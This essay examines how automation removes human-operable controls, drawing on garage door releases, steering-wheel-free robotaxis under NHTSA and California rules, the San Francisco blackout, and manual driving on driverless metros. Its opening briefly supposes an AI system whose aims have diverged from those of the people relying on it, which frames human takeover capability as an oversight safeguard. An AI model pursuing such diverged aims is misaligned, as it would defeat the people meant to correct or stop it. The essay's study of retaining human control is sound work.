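# Physical and Organizational Redesign That Removes Human-Operable Interfaces

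## Operating, stopping and supervising a machine

Companies that automate a task often redesign the machine, building or procedure around the automation. Robots can fetch goods from a warehouse without aisles, a self-driving car can be built without a steering wheel, and software can approve a payment without waiting for a signature. These redesigns remove human-operable interfaces, which are the controls, information, physical access and authority that let a person run a system rather than only watch it.

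The claim at issue is that human-operable interfaces are easier to remove than to restore, so handing work over to automation is easier than taking it back. If this is right, it would matter most when the machine is an AI system whose aims have diverged from those of the people relying on it. Testing the claim requires some distinctions that people tend to blur when they talk about "keeping a human in control."

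### The four parts of an interface

An electric garage door shows all four parts in one small machine. A motor pulls the door up and down, and springs help carry its weight. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Safety Standard for Automatic Residential Garage Door Operators* (2018) explains that every home opener sold in the United States must come with a way to detach the motor by hand. On most doors this is a red handle hanging below the motor. The Commission intended it for freeing people trapped under a door, but it also lets a resident lift the door during a power cut. CustomsMobile's *Additional entrapment protection requirements*, a copy of the rule as it stood in February 2026, specifies that the handle must adjust to a height of six feet and release a jammed door under a pull of no more than 50 pounds.

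Cut off the cord, and the resident has lost the control. The door stays coupled to a dead motor.

The need for information is easier to overlook. Chamberlain Group's *How to Manually Open or Close a Garage Door*, a manufacturer's instruction page, warns owners to use the release only when the door is fully closed, if possible, because a door with weak or broken springs may fall without warning. The signs of trouble are a door that feels unusually heavy, slams shut or will not stay open. A resident who cannot tell what condition the springs are in cannot safely decide whether to pull the release handle, even if the handle works.

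A manual control can work and still be out of reach. Chamberlain Group notes that if a garage has no second entrance and its door has no keyed release on the outside, nobody outside can open the door by hand in a power cut, even though the handle inside is intact.

Authority rarely matters in a private garage, but suppose the garage belongs to an apartment block and, after an accident, the manager forbade tenants to touch the release. A tenant who obeys has to wait for a technician, even if the handle works and the tenant knows the springs are sound. In a chemical plant or a bank, a lack of authority can be enough to keep someone from operating the machine.

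Engineers often use a narrower definition. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) defines human-system interfaces as the parts of a plant that staff interact with to do their jobs, chiefly alarms, information displays and controls. This definition leaves out access and authority, presumably because a control room already has authorized people in it. The wider definition is more useful here because a redesign around automation may remove both the room and the people.

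Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that a person overseeing an AI system needs causal power over the system or its effects, and "epistemic access", meaning enough knowledge of the situation to see what to do and when. They also require self-control and fitting intentions, which are properties of the person rather than the equipment. Someone who can only observe does not meet these conditions. Neither does someone who has only what they call pseudo-options, such as pressing a stop button that does not work or taking actions that nobody in the workplace takes into account.

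### Stopping, supervising and running

A person may be able to operate, stop or supervise a machine without being able to do the other two. Someone operates a motorized garage door by detaching the motor and lifting the door, stops it by unplugging the opener, and supervises it by following its position on a phone and occasionally sending a command. Much confusion about automated systems comes from treating one of these abilities as proof of another.

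An emergency stop halts a system but does not let a person carry on its work. Halting is enough only where standing still is harmless, which is not the case for an aircraft in flight or a garage door resting on somebody's leg. The federal rule therefore requires that a garage door opener be able to reverse a moving door within two seconds, and that it reopen a door that has not fully closed within thirty seconds. A manual override, unlike a stop, lets a person replace the automation's commands with their own.

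Supervision is the broadest of the three ideas. HFES, the professional society for human-factors specialists, has described it as six functions: planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing problems, intervening if necessary, and learning from experience. A supervisor may do all six well while the machine does all of the work. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) reduces oversight to monitoring and intervening, and sets conditions for each. Monitoring requires that the relevant signs be available and that the overseer notice them and read them correctly. Intervening requires a feasible action and a person with the authority, skill and willingness to take it. Many of the interventions the paper lists, such as correcting an output, halting a process, escalating a decision or retraining a model, either leave the automation doing the job or leave the job undone.

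Gaube and colleagues also discuss handover, in which people take over when the AI fails or reaches the limit of its competence. They rank it as the least demanding of three ways oversight can reduce harm, below spotting errors and teamwork in which the person and the AI do better together than either does alone. The ranking makes sense for one of their examples, a radiologist checking software that reads head scans, because the radiologist already has the scan, the training and the right to write the report. It fits less well when a machine has been rebuilt without a place for a driver, since a person might detect every error and still have no means of taking over.

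Robotaxis show how separate the abilities to operate, stop and supervise a machine can be. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, employs remote staff to advise its cars in confusing situations. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), these agents do not drive or continuously monitor any vehicle. They answer requests from the driving software, which may use or reject the answer. In February 2026, about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reported one exception, a US-based team for crashes and safety incidents that could move a stopped vehicle.

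Remote agents' advice influences what the cars do. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on seven companies by the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on wrong information from a remote agent. But the agents could not take over as the fleet's drivers, because 70 people could not drive 3,000 cars even if every desk had a steering wheel.

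### Degrees of removal

The removal of a control can be divided into five degrees, ordered roughly by how much else has to work before a person can take over.

In the mildest case, the controls are present but unused. *Autonomous shipping*, from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, describes such a ship as its lowest degree of autonomy. Some operations run automatically and at times unsupervised, but seafarers on board are ready to take control, so no one else is needed to restore human operation.

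An owner may keep a control but hide or lock it. Engineers may provide such a control for rare use and place it out of reach of passengers or passers-by. A household example is the outside release on a garage door, a small round lock near the top panel. To use it, a person needs the key and must know that the lock is there and what it does. Turning the lock only disconnects the motor, as Chamberlain Group stresses, so somebody must still lift the door.

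A third possibility is that the control remains only in software. *Soft Controls* (Stubler, O'Hara and Kramer, 2000), written for the US nuclear regulator, contrasts "soft" controls, which connect to the plant through software, with the hard-wired devices of a conventional control room, each of which has a fixed place and function. A soft control may be quicker and clearer in normal use, but it fails if the computer behind it fails, and an operator who wants to overrule the software has to send that command through software too.

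A person who can control a machine only remotely also relies on a communications link. In the IMO's third degree of autonomy, for example, people control a ship from another location, with no seafarers aboard. Tesla told Markey's office that its remote staff can take over a vehicle and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour. The car companies that gave figures for delay reported one-way averages of between 100 and 300 milliseconds, and the office cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. If the link fails, remote staff who could drive a car no longer can. Several companies said that a car that cannot reach its remote staff in time will typically pull over.

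The last case is a machine with no controls for running it. Cars without steering wheels or pedals are an example, at least for their occupants. A person may still be able to stop such a machine, but would have to build controls before running it.

The order is not a strict ranking of risk, since a remote station with a trained crew on shift may serve better in an emergency than a locked panel whose key is missing. It also does not measure how advanced the automation is. The IMO's fourth and highest degree of autonomy is a ship whose operating system can make decisions and determine actions by itself, but the definition does not specify whether the ship has a bridge. Such a ship might carry a complete set of manual controls, while a remotely controlled ship, with a person making every decision, might have none on board. Designers can therefore raise autonomy without removing controls, and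 people's ability to take the work back depends on whether the controls are removed.

### Means, skill and permission

Controls, information and physical access are the means of operating, stopping or supervising a machine, and authority is permission to use them. Skill belongs to the person, so it falls outside the definition of an interface, but people can lose it even when all the controls remain in place.

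The standard account of that loss, given by the psychologist Bainbridge in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), is that physical skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator who has long monitored an automated process may now be an inexperienced one. The operator is also likely to take over when something has gone wrong and more skill than usual is needed.

Operators can have the means and skill to run a machine but lack permission. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. This is a single anecdote, but it shows the distinction: the switch worked and the operators evidently thought they could run the plant, yet the process stayed automatic only while a manager was there.

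In the opposite case, a person has permission to control a machine but no means of doing so. In May 2026 the IMO adopted a safety code for autonomous cargo ships, which is voluntary for now and took effect on 1 July. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human crew* (2026) states that the master (captain) keeps overall responsibility at all times, even when not aboard. If the data link failed, a captain ashore would still have the legal duty and the authority but could not control the ship. Gaube and colleagues call the general problem an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the agency to prevent it. The code does address this. Shipping Telegraph's *IMO adopts first ever global code for autonomous ships* (2026) reports that crew, on board or remote, should be able to interpret the system's outputs, verify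 its decisions, and intervene or override it if required.

It can be hard to tell which of the three is missing, as the garage door shows again. The 2017 wildfires in Northern California killed more than 40 people. *SB 969* (2018), an analysis of a later bill by the California Assembly Committee on Housing and Community Development, refers to reports that at least five of them died because they could not drive out of their garages during power outages. Yet most garages have a manual override, as CBS News' *People Trapped In Garages During Wine Country Wildfires Inspire New Law* pointed out, and nobody needed permission to use it.

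The evidence on what went wrong is thin. CBS News reported that the remains of at least five people lay where garages had stood, but this does not show whether anyone had pulled the release handle. DASMA (2018), the trade association of door makers, wrote that some elderly victims had reportedly been unable to use the release or lift the door. The Press Democrat's *Gov. Jerry Brown signs Sen. Bill Dodd’s wildfire-inspired garage door safety bill* reported that many survivors, particularly older ones, described the same trouble, and that the senator who wrote the bill had needed a friend's help with a heavy wooden door. Some residents may have lacked the skill to use the release because they did not know about the handle. Others had a release they could not use, because it only works for people who can reach the handle and lift the door. DASMA's *Opening a Motorized Garage Door to Exit a Home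 Through the Garage* (2018) acknowledges that small children cannot reach a handle six feet up.

Practice would have helped the first group, and a lighter or better balanced door would have helped the second. California instead required new openers to have a backup battery from July 2019. The battery helps both groups by keeping the motor running during a power cut, but it doesn't make the door any easier to open by hand. DASMA advises replacing the battery after two to five years. If a household forgets and the battery fails, it has to use the red handle again in a power cut.

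## Removing controls at the design stage: cars without steering wheels or pedals

US car safety rules mostly assumed that cars would have steering wheels and brake pedals, because nobody drafting the rules expected a car without a driver. These controls therefore had weaker protection than the manual release on garage door openers, which federal regulators deliberately required. Regulators are now removing the assumption from the car rules, and Zoox and Tesla already carry passengers in cars that have neither a steering wheel nor pedals.

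### Rules that assumed a driver

New cars in the United States must meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes. They cover equipment such as brakes, lamps, windshields and airbags. In a request for public comment on automated vehicles, NHTSA acknowledged that it had historically assumed a human driver. The clearest example is Standard 135, which covers the brakes of cars and light trucks. According to *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Sidley, the standard dates from 1995 and requires a foot pedal for the main brakes and a hand or foot control for the parking brake.

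Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no federal official approves a model before it goes on sale. NHTSA investigates when a certified vehicle appears not to comply. A company with a pedal-free car can therefore decide that the pedal rule does not apply to the car, certify it and see whether NHTSA objects. Otherwise, the company can ask for an exemption or wait for the rule to change.

Exemptions are temporary and cover few vehicles. The Federal Register's *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption* explains that an applicant must meet one of four statutory grounds and that the exemption must serve the public interest. Zoox argued that the standards would prevent it from selling a car at least as safe overall as one that complied. A company exempted on this ground may deploy at most 2,500 exempt vehicles in any 12 months. That is enough for a trial, but Tesla's strategy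 depends on making millions of Cybercabs, according to Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026).

Changing the rules removes the cap altogether, and NHTSA made them easier to change in 2022, when it defined the term "manually operated driving controls" while updating 13 crash-protection standards. The term covers controls that an occupant uses to steer or change speed continuously and in real time, if they are placed where an occupant can use them, whether or not anyone is doing so. NHTSA can now amend an old standard by adding a few words. For example, NHTSA (2026) proposed in March that a car need not display its gear position "in a vehicle without manually operated driving controls".

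By the end of July the agency had proposed similar changes to its standards on windshield wiping and defrosting, tire labels and brakes. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* lists other standards the agency intends to revise, including those on mirrors, lighting, dashboard controls and stability control. The agency expects that individual exemptions may no longer be necessary once it has finished these revisions.

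As a side effect, this method can discourage manufacturers from keeping controls in reserve. It classifies cars by whether they have manually operated driving controls, and a car that has them must meet every existing requirement for a human driver. A manufacturer that wanted to leave out the pedals and mirrors but keep a small steering device for emergencies might find that the device made all the old requirements apply again, in which case the cheapest way to comply would be to remove every control.

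### The case against the brake pedal

On June 26, 2026, NHTSA proposed limiting the brake standard's requirement for foot and hand controls to vehicles with manually operated driving controls. The agency mainly argues that a pedal serves no purpose in a car that no human will ever drive. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs* calls such requirements "pointless barriers to innovative designs". NHTSA also argues in the proposal's official summary that the change would cut costs without making vehicles less safe.

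A second argument is that the pedal is a hazard because a passenger could step on it by mistake and override the automated driving system (the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task within set conditions). Crowell's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) adds that a passenger might press it deliberately. The risk is plausible, especially in a cabin with no driver's seat, where the pedal would have to be at some passenger's feet. However, Sidley and Crowell both describe it as a possibility and don't count incidents. The argument also applies only to a pedal that passengers can reach, so it doesn't justify leaving out a control behind a locked panel.

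NHTSA would not change the braking performance requirements. A car travelling at 100 kilometers per hour must still stop within 70 meters with cold brakes, and within 89 meters in at least one of two consecutive stops with hot brakes, according to Automotive Testing Technology International, a trade magazine. The parking brake must still hold the car on a 20 percent slope for five minutes and stay engaged by purely mechanical means. Braking commands would have to come from systems on board the car rather than from an outside signal. The brake warning light, which today has to face the driver, would have to be visible from every seat.

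Those brakes are harder for outsiders to test. Engineers currently attach a force sensor to the pedal and measure the stopping distance from the moment someone presses it, which they can do without the manufacturer's cooperation. Without a pedal, they would start measuring when the car's electronics send the braking command. Automotive Testing Technology International notes that the industry has not agreed which electronic signal corresponds to a person slamming on the brakes, so NHTSA would let each manufacturer specify it. An independent laboratory would then need the manufacturer's private list of signals to make the car brake.

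NHTSA's brake proposal expressly takes no position on how a passenger should tell the car to stop or how the car should respond. The agency plans to address these questions through its power over safety defects for now, and later through performance standards for automated driving, which do not exist yet. It is funding a three-year, $5 million consortium to help develop those standards. On the same day as the brake proposal, NHTSA also withdrew a plan for a voluntary program that would have offered exemptions in return for more reporting and public disclosure. Crowell reports that the agency expected few companies to join.

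NHTSA's old standard covered only the machinery and left the decision of when to brake to the driver, whom the states license. But the federal government may well finish removing its requirements for driver controls before it has a standard for the system that replaces the driver. The brake pedal requirement was still in force in September 2026, after NHTSA had extended the comment period by 30 days at a law firm's request.

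### Waymo, Zoox and the Cybercab

Three American robotaxi companies have made different choices about the controls. Waymo has kept the steering wheel and pedals in its cars, so it has not needed an exemption from the rules that require them. When a car gets stuck and remote advice does not help, someone can travel to it and drive it away.

Zoox, which Amazon owns, designed a carriage-style vehicle without a steering wheel, pedals or other conventional controls. In 2022 it self-certified the vehicle, maintaining that it met the existing rules. NHTSA opened an investigation, and Axios reports that the standoff lasted about two years before Zoox agreed to seek an exemption. In a letter from that dispute, Zoox stressed that it would not sell its vehicles and would therefore keep "direct control" of the fleet at all times. Such control lets Zoox, as the owner, withdraw all its cars from the road,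 but it does not give a person on the street any means of driving one.

Zoox applied for a commercial exemption in August 2025, and NHTSA granted it for parts of eight standards covering windshield defrosting, windshield wiping, lamps, rear visibility, brakes, impacts with the interior, glazing and crash protection. The exemption runs from July 31, 2026 to July 31, 2028 (NHTSA, 2026). NHTSA also sets conditions on the service through Operational Authorizations, which it can expand as the technology matures. Vimal (2026), in *Amazon's Zoox cleared for paid rides in steering-wheel-free robotaxis*, reported that the company planned to start charging fares in Las Vegas in August. Zoox had a fleet of 105 vehicles that summer, far below the cap.

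If a Zoox vehicle gets stuck, the company first tries remote assistance. Like Waymo's remote staff, Zoox's "TeleGuidance tacticians" give advice rather than drive the vehicle remotely. According to an earlier NHTSA permit for demonstration rides, they would monitor the vehicles and be available to help.

On June 20, 2026, remote guidance helped a Zoox vehicle in Las Vegas after its software had failed. The empty vehicle drove through heavy smoke into a fire scene without traffic cones around it, then braked hard, tried to steer away and stopped. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) records that it then backed out under a tactician's guidance. Quartz (2026) reported that Zoox recalled the software on its entire fleet and improved its detection of smoke. The remote link was working and only one vehicle needed rescue, so the incident is weak evidence about what would happen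 if a hundred got stuck at once.

General Motors (GM) had tried to build a similar vehicle, the Origin, for its robotaxi company Cruise. InsideEVs notes that Cruise asked for an exemption and never received one. In July 2024 GM dropped the Origin and planned to use the next Chevrolet Bolt, which has ordinary controls. GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, cited the Bolt's lower cost and regulatory uncertainty over the Origin's unusual design. Cruise has since shut down. The old standards therefore helped keep a steering wheel in a robotaxi program for a few years, though nobody had written them for that purpose.

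Tesla took the approach that Zoox had abandoned and certified its two-seat Cybercab as meeting every applicable standard, without an exemption. It began commercial service in Austin, Texas, on September 3, 2026. ABC News' *Musk launches steering-wheel-free taxi service in bet riders lose 'no control' fears* (2026) reported dozens of Cybercabs on the streets that day. NHTSA opened an audit the same day. Its opening notice, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), estimates that the audit concerns 1,000 vehicles and describes them as lacking "permanently attached, conventional manual controls".

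The words "permanently attached" hint that NHTSA suspects Tesla of using temporary controls to certify the Cybercab. On September 10, the agency sent Tesla an order with 21 requests, which the company had to answer under oath. According to Carscoops' *NHTSA Wants Tesla To Explain What Made Cybercab Street Legal* (2026), NHTSA asked whether a person can drive the car with temporarily attached controls, whether Tesla relied on such equipment to certify it, and, if so, how removing the equipment is compatible with a federal ban on disabling required safety features. The order does not establish that Tesla did any of this.

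Another request concerns the brake standard, which the agency says no manufacturer can meet without a foot control. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell*, thinks Tesla will probably argue that some rules for human-operated vehicles do not apply to a car that does all the driving itself. An incomplete or untruthful answer could cost the company up to $139 million.

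Tesla asked for eight more weeks, and NHTSA gave it until October 30. Tesla responded, but as of November 6 the public could not see its reasoning. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the public version of the response is one sentence declaring the entire file confidential.

Because of this secrecy, outsiders also cannot tell how reversible the design is. If technicians can plug in a steering device and drive a Cybercab, restoring human operation might take minutes and a box of equipment; otherwise, it might require redesigning the car.

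The Cybercab can be driven manually from its central touchscreen. *手动也能开走？！* (杰西卡, 2026), a Chinese article about the car, describes a virtual joystick with buttons around it for the brake, the horn and the doors. On August 30 an onlooker in Austin filmed a Cybercab that had parked too far from a charger for the cable to reach. An employee inside used the joystick to drive out of the space and reverse back in. At least two passengers later saw the same screen, apparently because of a glitch, but the joystick did not respond when they tried it. It probably requires staff permission, so an authorized employee can drive the car from inside but a passenger cannot.

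It is unclear whether this joystick counts as a manually operated driving control, but it seems to fit the federal definition because it sits within an occupant's reach and the employee in Austin used it to steer and change speed in real time. If NHTSA agreed, the Cybercab would still need a brake pedal after the proposed rule took effect. That would give Tesla a legal reason to remove the only control that lets a person inside move the car.

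### The San Francisco blackout

The best evidence on retrieving stuck robotaxis comes from a blackout in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, which cut electricity to roughly 130,000 customers and darkened traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars normally treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request for a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo said afterwards that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but had sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed. Some cars waited in the road for a response and added to the congestion.

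A paper from the California legislature counts about 1,593 stops lasting two minutes or more, while an official web page gives a figure of 1,500 stalled vehicles. These figures measure different things, because a car that waited at three dark intersections would account for three stops. The count of stops is also more believable, since 1,500 vehicles would have been half of Waymo's worldwide fleet two months later. The number of different cars that stopped was probably much smaller.

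People had to retrieve stuck cars manually at least 63 times, or about once for every 25 of the longer stops. Most of the cars got moving again without anyone coming to drive them, which counts in favor of remote assistance. But the remote system worked worst when the city most needed it, and one call to Waymo stayed on hold for 53 minutes.

A stopped car has usually reached what engineers call a minimal risk condition, a stable state that lowers the risk of a crash when the trip cannot continue. The term refers mainly to the risk of a crash involving the car itself. Stopping at a dark intersection may well have been the safer choice for each car, but dozens of stopped cars could block a street and delay a fire engine.

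The blackout is only limited evidence of how cars without steering wheels would have fared that evening, because the fleet had controls and there was no matching fleet without them for comparison. But it shows how many cars needed a person to come and move them, and the other ways of moving them all have weaknesses.

Like a steering wheel, a Cybercab-style touchscreen would still have required an authorized person to reach each car. That person would also have needed to know the interface, and the screen would have needed to work. If it did, the extra delay might be small.

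Remote driving would have avoided the journey, but it depends on people and a data link. Tesla's remote staff can drive a car only at low speed, which is enough to clear an intersection. On December 20, however, there were too few remote workers to keep up. A company could hire more for emergencies, but it would have to pay them to sit idle the rest of the time, which is nearly always. A blackout can also disrupt mobile networks.

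The last resort is a tow truck. If ten trucks were available and each tow took 40 minutes, including the drive through stopped traffic, clearing 63 cars would take more than four hours. These numbers are invented, and a city with more trucks would finish sooner. But a tow truck occupies a lane while it works, needs room to load and can usually take only one car at a time, whereas a driver with access to a steering wheel can clear the lane in a minute or two. Without steering wheels, the cars could still have been moved, but the slowest cases would have taken longer.

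### What California requires

California had already passed a law about such situations, Assembly Bill 1777 of 2024, but it was not yet in force. The bill added section 38751 to the state's Vehicle Code, effective July 2026. The section covers, among other things, how emergency responders can get a driverless car out of the way.

The provision requires a company to give emergency responders access to a vehicle's manual override only if the vehicle has one. If it doesn't, a remote operator must be able to immobilize or move the vehicle. The provision does not require manufacturers to install an override. A Waymo car has a steering wheel, so the company must let a firefighter use it. A vehicle without one, like Zoox's, can comply through remote staff alone.

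Immobilizing a car amounts to an emergency stop, which protects a paramedic kneeling in front of it. To clear the road, responders need the car moved, which requires something closer to an override. On a literal reading, a company whose operators could hold a car still but not move it might satisfy the law, although the legislature is very unlikely to have wanted a car to block a narrow street that leads to a fire.

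With the remote option, responders also depend on someone answering. The 53-minute hold was a nuisance when a person could get into the cars and drive them. If only a remote operator could move them, the same hold would leave a fire crew with little to do except call a tow truck or push. The proposed federal brake rule adds another dependency because it requires on-board systems to operate the brakes. This is sensible protection against a lost signal, but a remote operator's command to stop would presumably pass through the car's own electronics, which may be what has failed.

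If Tesla brings the Cybercab to California, it will face the same difficulty under state law as under the federal definition. The touchscreen joystick could well count as an override, and Tesla would then have to give responders access to it. If Tesla removed the joystick, it would no longer have that duty and could rely on remote staff. Under both sets of rules, a company has to do more if it keeps some manual control than if it keeps none.

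### The fire chief and the regulator

Matthew McElearney, chief of the Austin Fire Department, wants federal regulators to require steering wheels. *Firefighters Say There's a Glaring Issue With Tesla's Cybercab* (Wilkins, 2026) reports his complaint that the car's touchscreen controls need power, limit its speed and take some training or finesse. They may also not work for a firefighter who is wearing gloves or covered in dust and sweat. McElearney fears that somebody will try to roll the car slowly with their fingertips and "it zigs when it's supposed to zag".

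Of these objections, the ones about gloves and precision are the most convincing. Firefighters already know how to use a steering wheel, and it works the same way for a stranger in a hurry as for the car's owner. A low top speed hardly matters when the job is to clear a lane. Loss of power is a problem for any electric car, since a dead motor will not drive the wheels whatever controls the car has, and a parking brake that holds mechanically will stay on. A conventional steering wheel still helps in that case, because its mechanical linkage lets someone steer while others push or winch the car.

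Training can help with some of this. *Austin first responders train to handle Tesla Cybercabs as severe weather approaches* (Leh, 2026) reports that Austin's first responders had completed a course on handling Cybercabs by the end of September. But every department in a city with robotaxis would need a course for each company's design, and would have to repeat it as crews and software changed.

NHTSA shares McElearney's worry about emergencies but concludes that the automation should be improved. In a letter to developers on July 8, 2026, NHTSA administrator Jonathan Morrison described a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders (NHTSA, 2026). Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flares, smoke and cones. Morrison called this unacceptable and told companies to fix it, but he did not ask for a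 steering wheel or any other control that a responder could use.

If the software improves enough, Morrison's approach prevents more trouble than McElearney's, because cars that stay out of fire scenes don't have to be driven out of them. Zoox's recall shows how this can work. After one vehicle made a mistake in smoke, the company changed the software in all 105 within weeks, which no hardware in the cabin could have achieved. A steering wheel also doesn't help a crew that is too busy to send someone to a stopped car.

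Software updates deal with problems that engineers have seen and understood, while a control that a stranger can operate is for other problems, including the evening when thousands of traffic lights go out and the remote staff stop answering. The hazard that NHTSA attributes to brake pedals does not rule out such a control, because McElearney's crews could use one that passengers cannot reach. A locked steering device, or one that responders carry and plug in, might satisfy both sides. However, under the federal definition, a built-in device could bring back the pedal and mirror requirements that manufacturers want to avoid, and it is unclear how NHTSA would treat a plug-in one.

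## Controls kept in reserve: driverless metro trains

Many driverless metro trains already have a driving control that trained staff can use in an emergency, which is what the Austin fire chief wants for robotaxis. The control is typically a small desk at the front of the train, often under a locked cover to keep passengers from using it.

Such a desk is a reserve control, meaning a manual control kept in an automated system for rare use. It must let a person run the system, and normal service must not depend on it. A passenger alarm doesn't qualify, because it can hold a train at a platform but can't be used to drive it. Neither does the button a controller uses to clear a door fault, because the automation then continues as before. Some remote-driving desks don't qualify because they are part of normal service. *Documentation of use cases for Remote Driving* (2025), from the EU research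 program Europe's Rail, describes a remote driver who takes full control when a train's automation degrades, but who also does routine jobs such as bringing trains from the depot to the station. This routine use is probably an advantage, because it keeps the drivers in practice.

### What the grades of automation leave to people

An international standard divides train operation into five grades. The table follows the British rail regulator's guidance, *Goal-setting Principles for Railway Health and Safety* (Office of Rail and Road, 2024), and the Paris operator RATP's description of grade 2.

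| Grade | What the system does | What staff do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sets the points (movable rails at junctions) | Drive by sight and keep a safe distance from other trains |
| 1 | Keeps trains apart and partly supervises their speed | Drive, watch the track and work the doors |
| 2 | Drives the train | Work the doors, authorize departure, watch the track and handle surprises |
| 3 | Drives and guards against collisions | Travel on the train, handle emergencies and sometimes work the doors |
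| 4 | Runs the train with nobody from the operator aboard | Help with emergencies from a control center |

People still have a good deal to do at Grade 4. Under the British principles, when an obstacle detector stops a train, an authorized person must decide whether it may continue and record the suspected cause. After engineering work has closed part of a line, a train without passengers must run through that part first. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch's *Derailment near Deptford Bridge station* (2009) describes a London accident in which the first automatic train of the morning from Lewisham derailed after hitting a steel drilling jig that engineers had used on the track. Nobody was hurt.

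*Global Metro Figures 2024* (2025), from the international public transport association UITP, counts 60 cities with at least one grade 4 line at the end of 2023, up from 13 in 2000. Those lines totaled 2,279 kilometers, or 11 percent of the world's metro network, after growing by 75 percent in three years. Riyadh has since opened six such lines. Trackopedia's *Automated metro lines could double in length by 2030* reports a forecast of more than 3,400 kilometers by the end of the decade. The forecast starts from a lower 2023 figure, 1,686 kilometers, presumably because it counts different lines.

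### Driving a Docklands train by hand

London's Docklands Light Railway has run without drivers since 1987, but a passenger service agent travels on every train. The agent normally checks tickets and helps passengers. The Office of Rail and Road places the railway at roughly grade 3, although its technology could support grade 4.

The agent can drive from the front of the train in either of two manual modes. While the signaling works, the train's automatic protection stays on and applies the brakes if the agent goes too fast or sets off before the route is ready. If the signaling fails completely, the agent uses "emergency shunt", which has limited automatic protection and a top speed of 20 kilometers per hour, compared with 80 in normal service. Only the control center can authorize it. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch's *Derailment of a Docklands Light Railway train near West India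 Quay station* (2010) sets out the procedure for moving a stranded train:

1. The agent goes to the driving position at the leading end, selects emergency shunt and confirms the train's location with the controller.
2. The controller specifies where the move will start and end, its direction, the points along the way, and the mode to select on arrival.
3. The controller reserves the route, which should lock every set of points in the right position.
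4. Once the controller gives permission, the agent drives with a joystick, trying to stay between 15 and 19 kilometers per hour.
5. At each set of points, the agent checks an illuminated indicator beside the track. If it does not show the right setting, the agent stops and calls the controller.

Staff had to use this mode across the whole railway on March 10, 2009, after major signaling failures. They drove every train by hand for the first hour of service, from 5:30 a.m. This kept some service going, but with only six trains instead of the usual 30, and none was allowed to exceed a quarter of the railway's top speed.

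The signaling recovered and then failed repeatedly around one junction. At 10:02 an agent was driving a train with 80 passengers through the junction at about 10 kilometers per hour when the points moved in front of it and it derailed. No one was injured. The controller had not reserved the points, believing the train was already on the stretch of track where its presence would lock them. A software change eight days earlier had made these points switch automatically whenever nothing was holding them, and nobody had formally told the controllers. The indicator should have shown a red bar, but its lamp had a corroded pin and stayed dark, which the agent did not notice.

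Six weeks later, another controller reserved the same points correctly, but they moved anyway. The reservation had lapsed as the train passed from one signaling computer's area to the next. This time the controller saw the problem and cut the power before the train reached the points.

In both cases, the fault was in the signaling and trackside equipment needed for manual driving, not in the trains' driving controls. Automatic trains did not need the indicator, so they could run normally past a broken one. The maintenance team had not received a list of failed indicators since May 2008. An engineer who knew about the software change left it off the list of operating restrictions, judging that it would not affect the control center's procedures. An operator that wants to rely on a reserve control therefore has to maintain equipment that its automatic trains never use, and check that each software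 update still works for manually driven trains.

### Sixty stranded trains in Vancouver

Vancouver's SkyTrain does not assign staff to individual trains. Attendants move around the network, and if a train gets stuck, an attendant has to reach it before anyone can drive it. McNeil Management Services' *SkyTrain Service Disruptions on July 17 and July 21, 2014* (2014), an independent review for the transit authority, describes how this worked during two major failures in one week.

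On July 21, an electrician using an uninsulated screwdriver tripped a circuit breaker at the control center. The control room lost its radios, telephones and most of its screens. The trains kept running, but staff assumed they had stopped. Thirteen minutes later, they reset the power panel, which cut off the computers that commanded the trains, and every train halted where it was. If the staff had known the trains were still moving, they could have used a procedure that brings each one to a station before stopping it.

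The computers were working again by 1:13 p.m. Before trains could resume, attendants had to drive nearly 60 of them by hand to places where the control system could recognize them, and then enter them into the system one at a time. This took nearly four hours, and normal service did not return until 5:17 p.m. The whole system was shut for nearly five hours, and attendants used manual driving only to recover the trains, not to run a reduced service.

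About 45 attendants and field supervisors were on duty across the network, fewer than the number of trains. A safety rule also allowed staff to drive only one train manually at a time. An attendant who had reached a train full of passengers might have to wait while a colleague drove another train elsewhere.

After about half an hour, some passengers opened the doors and began walking along the track. Controllers cut the power to protect them, which turned off the ventilation and made it impossible to drive any train on the affected sections. It took three hours to get everyone out and check that the track was clear. The driving controls were therefore most useful in the first half hour, but too few people were in place to use them then.

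McNeil Management Services recommended that attendants be able to reach a stopped train within about 20 minutes and drive several trains at once, with passengers still aboard, to the nearest stations. The British principles are more cautious and describe manual driving as a way to recover a train after passengers have left it. McNeil also recommended software that lets trains rejoin the control system automatically. This software was available when SkyTrain upgraded its controls in 1994, but the upgrade did not include it. On July 21, it would probably have saved more time than extra staff, because most of the manual driving was needed only to return trains to the control system after the computer lost track of them.

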